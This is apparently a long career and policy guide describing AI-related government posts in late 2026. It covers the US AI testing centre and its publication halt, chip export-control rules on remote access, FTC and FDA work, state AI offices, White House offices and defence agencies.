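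American officials who want to expand CAISI have not yet found the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish it in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be ten times its current budget and roughly the same as the budget of Britain's institute.

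The difference in funding limits what each institute can attempt. A simulation that takes five months to build and stays useful for one generation of models is expensive. Running existing benchmarks on a downloaded model costs much less, and a small team can do it in weeks. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 in the 22 days after its release and published a summary nine days later.

### Two renamings and the June order

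The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2024 it tested unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart and published the results. That November the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

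The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, its mission now included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. The network also changed its name, and by March 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It publishes shared advice on how to test models, but it has no power over its members or companies.

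The second American renaming, in autumn 2026, changed only the centre's name. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, had a bigger effect on its work. The order put the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the classified tests of models' hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In March NIST had described CAISI as the "central hub" for model testing across the government, but the order gave the most sensitive hacking tests to other agencies.

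### The halt to published evaluations

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restraining CAISI because of national security concerns. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supports the NSA's role but asks the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argues that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August members of Congress were still asking about the halt, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

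But the halt was not complete. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. By early December NIST also listed a report on the next Chinese model (GLM-5.3), joint work with UK AISI, and advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance. The halt may have covered mainly American models, or the administration may have relaxed it. The government has not said which.

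Even before June, CAISI had reasons to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, whereas its agreements with American companies provide for sharing results confidentially. Someone who joins to test American models can therefore expect much of their work never to be published, whatever the administration's current policy.

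There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and a list of what the government can detect could help a foreign intelligence service. But UK AISI published its success rates, costs and main caveats for two American models while working with Britain's national cyber agency. The American centre could probably publish similar summaries without much added risk.

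### Whether closeness to the president helps

Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that such ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence would help because the centre depends on cooperation, and a company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model early if it thinks the president's staff will ask about the results. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check compliance. CAISSI is an obvious candidate to do this, but it would have trouble without White House support.

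The centre's funding has not increased so far. It was still $10 million a year in November, when the Associated Press described the informal reporting to the White House. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may sincerely want competent government testing, but it also has an obvious reason to prefer a tester that can't block releases over a regulator with that power.

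Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Officials could do so without changing any numbers, by delaying a report until the model is in wide use or by choosing not to test it. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and repeat the tests for which CAISI used public benchmarks, but only the government and the developer can check a result on an unreleased American model, so independence matters most for those tests.

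The record supports the critics more than the supporters, since the centre's publications have already been restricted and its budget has not grown. But the restriction came in June, months before the reported change in who the centre answers to, so its formal place under NIST had not protected it. That protection is even weaker now, because the head of NIST, a political appointee, became the centre's acting director after two directors left in 2026. The testers no longer have a separate director who could defend an unwelcome report.

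UK AISI is also close to the prime minister. Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors wrote publicly to the prime minister in late November, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute kept publishing, so being close to the government doesn't by itself stop a testing institute from doing so.

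The British institute's independence has not faced a hard test, though. The models in the December report came from a foreign company that had already announced its own "Critical" rating, so the findings did not embarrass ministers. The October package that gave the institute £120 million also included up to £200 million in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, and a report that seriously damaged either company could put those credits at risk.

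Obernolte's approach may protect the American centre better than a patron in the White House would. A law could give it a budget, a fixed mission and a duty to publish summaries, and no president could cancel these by order. Congress could still underfund the centre, and the administration could appoint a weak director.

### Ways in when the centre isn't hiring

CAISI was recruiting in December 2025, when NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, AI researchers, biologists, and experts in cybersecurity and measurement to register. By the following autumn hiring had stopped, and the careers page still listed no openings on 19 November 2026. The page can change at short notice, so candidates may want to check it again before ruling the centre out.

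The 2025 notice also offered guest researcher posts and collaborations through non-profits, neither of which requires the centre to create a permanent job. Someone who wants to do evaluation work now could join one of the centre's research partners, such as METR or RAND, and might contribute to government evaluations from there. A partner can publish its own work when the centre can't, though a developer may restrict what the partner says about an unreleased model.

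## Regulators and export-control offices

Regulatory authority is the legal power to bind companies. An office with this authority can forbid a sale, demand records or seek a penalty, whereas a testing institute can usually only ask a company to cooperate.

The people who use this power do four jobs. Rule-writers draft the text that companies must follow. Licensing officers decide whether a company may make a particular sale or put a product on the market. Investigators establish what a company did. Enforcement lawyers choose which cases to bring, and they negotiate or argue for the penalty. An engineer can be useful in all four jobs, but the daily work differs. A rule-writer may spend months on one definition, while a licensing officer works through a queue of applications.

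### How the remote-access rule came about

For years the United States restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect from 19 November, is meant to stop this. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

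In 2025, well before the bureau acted, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. The bureau's rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response.

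Two divisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security would normally do most of the drafting, one specialising in regulatory policy and the other in AI, computers and telecommunications. The published rule lists their directors as the contacts for questions. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules. The Treasury secretary had publicly criticised the Commerce Department two days earlier, which may explain the wording.

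Other departments usually comment on the bureau's drafts, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews major rules. In this case the other departments supplied the text, and Commerce put it into force because only Commerce had the legal power to do so.

Somebody also has to estimate what a rule will cost. The bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation studies how controls affect American industry. An early outside figure for this rule comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total is hard to interpret because a delayed contract may go ahead once the customer has a licence, and a data centre that loses a Chinese customer may find another.

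The bureau issued an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond, and officials can then amend the text. Industry requests sometimes lead to changes. In January 2025 the bureau revised its rules for chip factories after companies asked for more ways to show that they had checked their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). But informal contact has become harder. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

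### Where an engineer changes the rule

The remote-access control applies above a certain amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is roughly

trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

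Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A data centre therefore reaches the threshold when it provides about 760 H100s to a Chinese company.

The threshold also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two such sites needs a licence. But nearly every cloud company connects its sites, and a connection good enough for copying files overnight may be far too slow for training one model across both. A network engineer can suggest a test based on what the connection can do, whereas a lawyer could easily write a definition that covers every cloud company or one that a provider could escape by relabelling its network.

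The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, raises a similar problem. The same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model within a day, so officials need to know which records would show how the chips were used.

Companies also design products around thresholds. After the first chip controls, Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which kept it within the limits. In 2023 the bureau changed the parameters and required exporters to notify it about some chips just below the new limit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

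Legal definitions can cause as much trouble as technical ones. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration. The announcement left unclear whether sellers still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau confirmed a year later that they did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy chips without licences for 18 months, though officials dispute that any gap existed. The clarification created another uncertainty because it lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips but does not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026)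 noted.

### Licences and investigations

Licensing officers review remote-access applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The bureau has some experience of such reviews. Since January 2026 exporters have been able to seek approval to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 if they certify that US supply is sufficient, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and have safeguards against unauthorised remote use. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions. An officer needs some technical knowledge to tell whether the remote-use safeguards would stop a banned user from logging in. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review applications and object.

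The Megaspeed case shows what investigators do and how little control they may have over the outcome. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

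The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from the under secretary who runs the bureau. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges had been made public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed has said there was "no evidence" that it illegally shipped chips to China.

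The Entity List names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on it for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier declined to list about 100 other companies, including DeepSeek. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to protect relations with China. That is a legitimate concern for a cabinet secretary, but an investigator cannot resolve it with more evidence.

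### A strong rule with too few inspectors

The bureau is small for its responsibilities. In fiscal 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, an undated report in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, describes objections from both parties to later proposed cuts. In mid-2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

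The bureau has also lost experienced people. Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, two of its most senior career officials, left in early 2025. Kurland spent years as a senior enforcement official at the bureau before discussing the new rule from a think tank in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). Former officials told CBS News of "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026).

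A post with legal power may have little influence if its office can't carry out enough inspections to deter violations. Suppose a rule covers 200 data centres and the bureau can inspect 20 a year, so a violator has a 10% chance of being caught. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale worth $100 million, with a profit of $40 million, could bring a fine of $200 million, but the expected fine is only $20 million, so the sale is still profitable on average. The bureau would have to inspect more than 40 data centres a year for the expected fine to exceed the profit.

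If a rule-writer lowers the threshold so that the rule covers 400 data centres, the chance of inspection falls to 5%, and the stricter rule deters this seller less than the old one did. Good intelligence would improve the odds. Prison or an export ban may frighten executives more than a fine, but either penalty still requires someone to find the violation.

Legal power matters more for companies that obey rules without being inspected. If SemiAnalysis's count is roughly right, the remote-access rule disrupted billions of dollars of business within about two weeks, long before inspectors could have visited many sites. Large cloud companies have lawyers, lenders and American customers, and can't risk losing their supply of chips, so a rule-writer can have a lot of influence over them but very little over a smuggler who uses shell companies.

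Hiring more inspectors would not solve every problem. CBS News, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), reported that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated Commerce investigators began passing cases to the FBI. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce" and that staff lacked the backing to enforce the law fully. These are insiders' accusations, and the department disputes the wider account. If they are accurate, investigators had the legal authority and the evidence but not their superiors' support. Anyone considering an enforcement post may want to ask who can close a case and whether that person must give a written reason.

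### Whether specialists write rules for incumbents

Critics of technical regulation argue that the few people who understand an industry tend to come from its largest companies, and that they write rules those companies can easily meet. The remote-access rule is some evidence for this. American companies don't need the new licence for the five named countries as long as the supplier reports the transaction, but their local competitors do. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) presents this as a gain for the big American cloud companies. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers without approved or authorised status to show that their products fall outside the controls.

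Complicated rules also create business for people who understand them. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reports that two lawyers with years of export-control work at the Justice and Commerce departments have started their own firm.

The main reply is that the exemption serves security because the United States can more easily inspect and punish a company based there. American companies are also still subject to the remote-access control itself. The New York Times reported that Oracle had a $7 billion deal to lease about 100,000 Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Tencent, and a deal of that size would be far above the threshold. Vague rules can favour incumbents too, because a small company can't afford a law firm to tell it whether it is a "bona fide operator".

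The charge is therefore fairly convincing against the exemption but much less so against the technical threshold, which costs some of the largest companies money. It also puts too much blame on specialists, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in June 2026 would set up technical advisory committees as part of a reform of licensing (Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). They could improve the bureau's definitions, but the critics will have a better case if large companies supply most of the members.

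### The Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration

The Federal Trade Commission mostly acts after a company has misled or harmed consumers, and it doesn't license AI products, so its AI work is largely investigation and enforcement. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Lawyers bringing such a case need someone who can tell whether the accuracy test was fair.

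The commission can also order companies to hand over information without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Its priorities change with its leaders. In December 2025 it cancelled its own year-old order against Rytr, which sold an AI tool for writing reviews, because its new leaders thought the order burdened innovation without a sound legal basis.

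The Food and Drug Administration has more power because most AI medical devices that pose significant risks need its permission before they go on sale. A reviewer might ask whether software that finds tumours works equally well on scans from different hospitals. Since an AI model may change after approval, reviewers can also assess a company's plan for which updates it will make and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application.

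This power also depends on how the agency defines the software it must review. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, so more of that software can reach the market without review. An expert who wants to influence medical AI may have more effect by working on the definition than by reviewing the products it still covers.

### State offices in California and New York

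California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

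From 2027, the California Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its definition of a frontier model. The job is small but could have large effects, because a fixed computing threshold may soon cover too many models or miss capable ones that need less training.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. Large developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

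State posts like these have some advantages over federal ones. They don't usually require a security clearance, and a new office gives its first employees unusual freedom to decide what a useful incident report contains. Their main weakness is that they depend on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could, and the office would then lose its main task. Candidates may want to check for either before accepting a job there.

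## White House, cabinet office and national security council posts

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule of November 2026, but only the Commerce Department had the legal power to issue it. The council is a central office, one that directs other agencies without running programmes itself. A central office can decide which problems the government takes up first, choose which agencies take part and settle disputes between them. It usually can't license a sale, fine a company or award a grant, so it has to persuade or pressure an agency that can.

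The homeland security secretary can order civilian agencies to fix insecure computer systems. Under Executive Order 14409, the secretary must consult the budget director and the president's national security adviser about defending government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The adviser cannot issue such orders, but a secretary who ignored the adviser's advice would risk an argument in front of the president.

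### Four offices that work on AI

The Office of Management and Budget has the most formal power of the central offices that deal with AI. It prepares the president's budget, reviews major rules, and controls when agencies can spend the money Congress gives them. In April 2025 it told agencies to have chief AI officers and to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses of AI. It employed about 518 people in mid-2026. The federal chief information officer, who oversees government computing, works there. Greg Barbaccia left that post in 2026 to return to the software company Palantir, according to Nextgov/FCW.

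Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president (Blevins, 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked there in 2025, says in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the office controls no budget and no step that other agencies have to pass through. When he left that August, it had perhaps 25 or 30 people and expected to grow. Former staff told him it had about 150 under President Biden. Ball believes the smaller office achieved considerably more, though he is not a neutral judge.

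The National Security Council's staff coordinate defence, diplomacy and intelligence, and they usually outrank OSTP on technology. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised the council, so earlier headcounts are out of date. Almost anything related to AI went to Ball by default. OSTP gained standing inside the White House, but Ball thinks it became weaker in dealing with departments. A cabinet secretary can resist one small office much more easily than a united White House.

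Who takes part in a decision also depends on who receives the papers. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House memorandum issued in June on AI in national security, went to 15 officials. The commerce secretary was not among them, although the Commerce Department tests AI models and controls chip exports. Ball says officials also classify discussions to keep people out, since an agency without a secure room or cleared staff can't attend.

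The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021, coordinates policy on computer security. The president's budget would keep it at 85 full-time employees, according to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that some of the office's AI-focused staff left in mid-2026. The law gave the director many duties but few powers that the president did not already have, so the director's influence depends on the president's trust.

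In spring 2026 that trust seemed to be missing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for an order on AI and hacking, reportedly because he thought the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Trump withdrew the order hours before the signing ceremony, and neither Bessent nor Cairncross had any warning. By Frazier's account, David Sacks, who no longer led White House AI policy, had told the president that AI companies were already cooperating and that the order might slow them down. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the same subject, on 2 June. Horizon Launchpad reports that Cairncross's office led much of the drafting, though he had no control over whether the president would sign.

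### Who fills the posts

Before political appointees start at the White House, the president's personnel office tests their loyalty. Ball recalls that the office also asked candidates to predict the president's view on something they had never discussed with him, such as legal liability for AI, and to defend the prediction.

Most White House staff are career officials, including some on a "detail", an arrangement that lends a federal employee to another office for a limited time. OSTP advertised two kinds of detail in April 2025, both open only to people who already worked for the federal government at the right grade:

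- The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Policy Advisor (Detail Opportunity)* (2025) listed $101,401 to $156,755, the range for GS-12 and GS-13 in Washington that year.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Assistant Director (Detail Opportunity)* (2025) listed $142,488 to $195,200, which covered GS-14 and GS-15.

A detail, or temporary assignment from another agency, gives a small office experienced people without creating permanent posts. But an official on detail often depends on the home agency for the next promotion, which is awkward when that agency is a party to the dispute the official is helping to settle. Someone outside government can't apply for a detail. They would have to join an agency first, win a political appointment, or come through an outside fellowship or secondment.

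Most newcomers have years of experience in Congress, agencies or think tanks. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, according to 80,000 Hours. Titles matter less than newcomers expect. Ball assumed he would need a promotion to "special assistant to the president", but found that nobody cared about ranks below assistant to the president. That was the highest rank, and his boss Michael Kratsios held it. Colleagues, many of them new to AI, invited Ball to meetings when they expected him to say something useful about it.

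Few appointees stay long. Ball left after four months and Cairncross after a little over a year. Nextgov/FCW reports that the Partnership for Public Service has found high turnover among Trump's appointees, both those confirmed by the Senate and those who don't need its approval.

### How Dean Ball drafted the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and set a 180-day deadline, according to CSET. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio were its official authors, but Ball did most of the writing. He joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, when nearly half the time had passed. He had done most of the research before joining, so by late April he had a draft that was about 75% the same as the published version.

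In Washington, the person responsible for a document's text is said to "hold the pen". Agencies send comments, and when these conflict, that person decides between them. This gave Ball a good deal of power in an office that had almost no formal power.

A draft normally goes to every agency with a stake in the issue ("equities" in Washington), and each agency has to approve it, a step officials call clearance. Ball worried that circulating the whole plan would cause leaks and long delays, so he split it up. The plan had three pillars with roughly a dozen objectives each, and every objective had a paragraph of explanation and a list of recommended actions. Each agency received only the objectives that concerned it, but it saw every action under those objectives, even if it appeared in just one. The plan mentioned the Commerce Department so often that Commerce received nearly everything.

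Ball compares the result to 20 or even 40 clearance processes running at once. The White House offices received the full text about a month before release, while the agencies saw it only at the very end and could clear only their own parts. He used AI to simulate agencies' objections before he heard the real ones, then spent two and a half months negotiating wording and visiting agencies to win over their leaders.

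According to Ball, no agency's leaders were surprised by their tasks in the plan. But he restricted who saw the draft, so an agency could not correct a mistake in a section that nobody had thought to send it. One of his reasons was to avoid comments from "some random career staffer" who had been in government for 30 years, but that person might be the only one who remembers why an agency abandoned the same idea years earlier.

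Trump announced the plan on 23 July 2025 alongside the vice president and five cabinet secretaries. It did not need a signature because it recommended actions without ordering them. The executive orders he signed with it did bind agencies, and they went through ordinary clearance. Ball limited the plan's more than 90 recommendations to things agencies could do with their existing powers and money, which helps to explain why CAISI received so many tasks on such a small budget.

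Carrying out the plan was harder than writing it. Ball advises setting deadlines or, better still, scheduling a presidential visit to a new facility, because nobody wants to be responsible for the president arriving at an empty site. If an agency still refuses, someone has to call the White House chief of staff. Ball announced his departure on 11 August, 19 days after the plan came out. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that implementation required entirely separate skills. Getting intelligence agencies to track Chinese AI companies, for instance, takes relationships that he had barely begun to build.

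### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, only two months after Clayton became Director of National Intelligence. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes a mandate to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Clayton shares the leadership with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

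*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which set a 120-day deadline. It therefore has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models themselves. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

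The leaders also told AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". The Force has no legal power to punish companies for delays, but its members have some power over them, since Ferguson's commission can investigate companies that mislead consumers and Michael's department is a large customer. That may be the main advantage of building a task force out of agency heads.

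The disadvantage is that all of these people already have demanding jobs, so their agencies' staff will probably have to do most of the work. Clayton has since been assigned to run the national cyber director's office as well while Kirsten Davies, the nominee to replace Cairncross, seeks Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Force had asked Clayton and Cairncross to run a working group together on the companies' voluntary safety pact, but Clayton now holds both men's positions.

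From spring 2025 to autumn 2026, the lead on AI passed from Sacks and OSTP to Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and then to Clayton. None of these moves required a vote in Congress. The administration's approach changed too. In 2025 Ball said the White House left export rules to the Commerce Department, and the budget director, Russell Vought, had told Statecraft that he opposed White House "czars" whose work overlaps with cabinet secretaries'. A year later there was an AI czar, and two other bodies were writing Commerce's chip rule. An adviser can join the leading office on AI and find within a year that the important meetings have moved elsewhere.

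Frazier proposes that Congress make such changes harder by giving the cyber director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy. Congress did something similar for trade. It created a special representative in 1962 because it thought the State Department was letting foreign policy distort trade negotiations, and it later wrote the office's leading role into law. A similar statute would give the cyber director's staff a stronger claim to be included in meetings, but the president could still take advice from others.

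### Number 10 and the Cabinet Office

Britain's central offices are 10 Downing Street, where the prime minister's staff work, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments and houses the secretariat for Britain's National Security Council. Parliament gives most legal powers to the secretaries of state who run departments, so Number 10 depends on them much as the White House depends on cabinet secretaries.

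In London, most of the staff are career civil servants, and the political appointees are called "special advisers". A 2010 law prevents special advisers from authorising public spending, managing career officials or using powers that Parliament has given to ministers. Their jobs end when the minister who chose them leaves office. The formal boundary between influence and authority is therefore clearer than in Washington, although it can still be very hard to refuse a special adviser who speaks for the prime minister.

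Prime ministers have also brought in AI specialists. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and then advised Keir Starmer for about six months. Ministers agreed at least partly with all 50 of his recommendations. Like Ball's plan, Clifford's was largely one person's work and needed departments to carry it out. But Clifford published his under his own name, with a separate government response, so readers could see which ideas ministers had accepted.

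Jade Leung later combined the adviser's role with a senior job at UK AISI. Someone with both jobs could brief the prime minister on test results without waiting for a report to pass through a department. Nobody at the White House has an equivalent position. But much of the practical work on AI is no longer done at the centre of the British government. In 2024 ministers moved the main digital teams, including one that builds AI tools for public services, from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

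### Influence and its costs

The best reason to work in a central office is that one person can do a lot there quickly. Ball wrote a strategy for the whole federal government during four months in a job without formal power. By his account, agencies soon began to cite the plan to justify projects it hadn't specifically called for. The White House is also one of the few places in government that can respond to a crisis within hours.

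The same speed makes the work exhausting and sometimes careless. Ball received policy memos with two hours to approve them and little of the background he needed. He estimates that a chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, and that people should arrive with theirs already worked out.

All staff, including career officials, must also advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them. Ball waited until he had left to argue publicly for a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and a clear limit on how many the United States sells to China. Someone who mainly wants to change a policy the president supports may have more freedom outside government. Even successful work may not last, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

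Short tenure is harder to judge. Ball plausibly argues that people who stay too long become territorial and block newcomers' ideas. But an agency official who had spent the summer of 2025 negotiating with him then had to start again with somebody else just as implementation began. A central office probably suits someone who has a finished proposal and the energy to push it for a few months better than someone who wants to see a programme through.

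People with a good proposal can also influence these offices without working in them. OSTP received just over 10,000 public comments on the Action Plan. Ball found a small number of them extremely useful, including specific suggestions on electricity for data centres, a subject he was still learning.

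## Defence and intelligence agencies

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, assigned most of its tasks to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They had 90 or 120 days to produce new buying procedures, test methods, training and an updated weapons rule. Their staff buy AI, test it, operate it, analyse foreign AI and write policy on its use. These five kinds of work need different skills, and a job advertised as "AI specialist" could involve any of them.

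### The five jobs and their offices

Buyers decide what the department needs, choose a supplier and negotiate the terms. Bonnie Evangelista, for example, helped found the Tradewinds Marketplace, which the department uses to find commercial AI and data products. In October 2026 she moved to lead drone buying (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of her new office, which manages unmanned systems, only that July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

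Testers find out whether a system works and how it fails. Many work at the Army, Navy and Air Force research laboratories, which also develop systems. The NSA has a growing role in testing. NSPM-11 required the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by early October.

Operators use AI in the agencies' daily work. In October the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI helps to manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Operators of such a system have to catch classification labels that are too low, which can expose secrets, and labels that are too high, which can keep documents from colleagues who need them.

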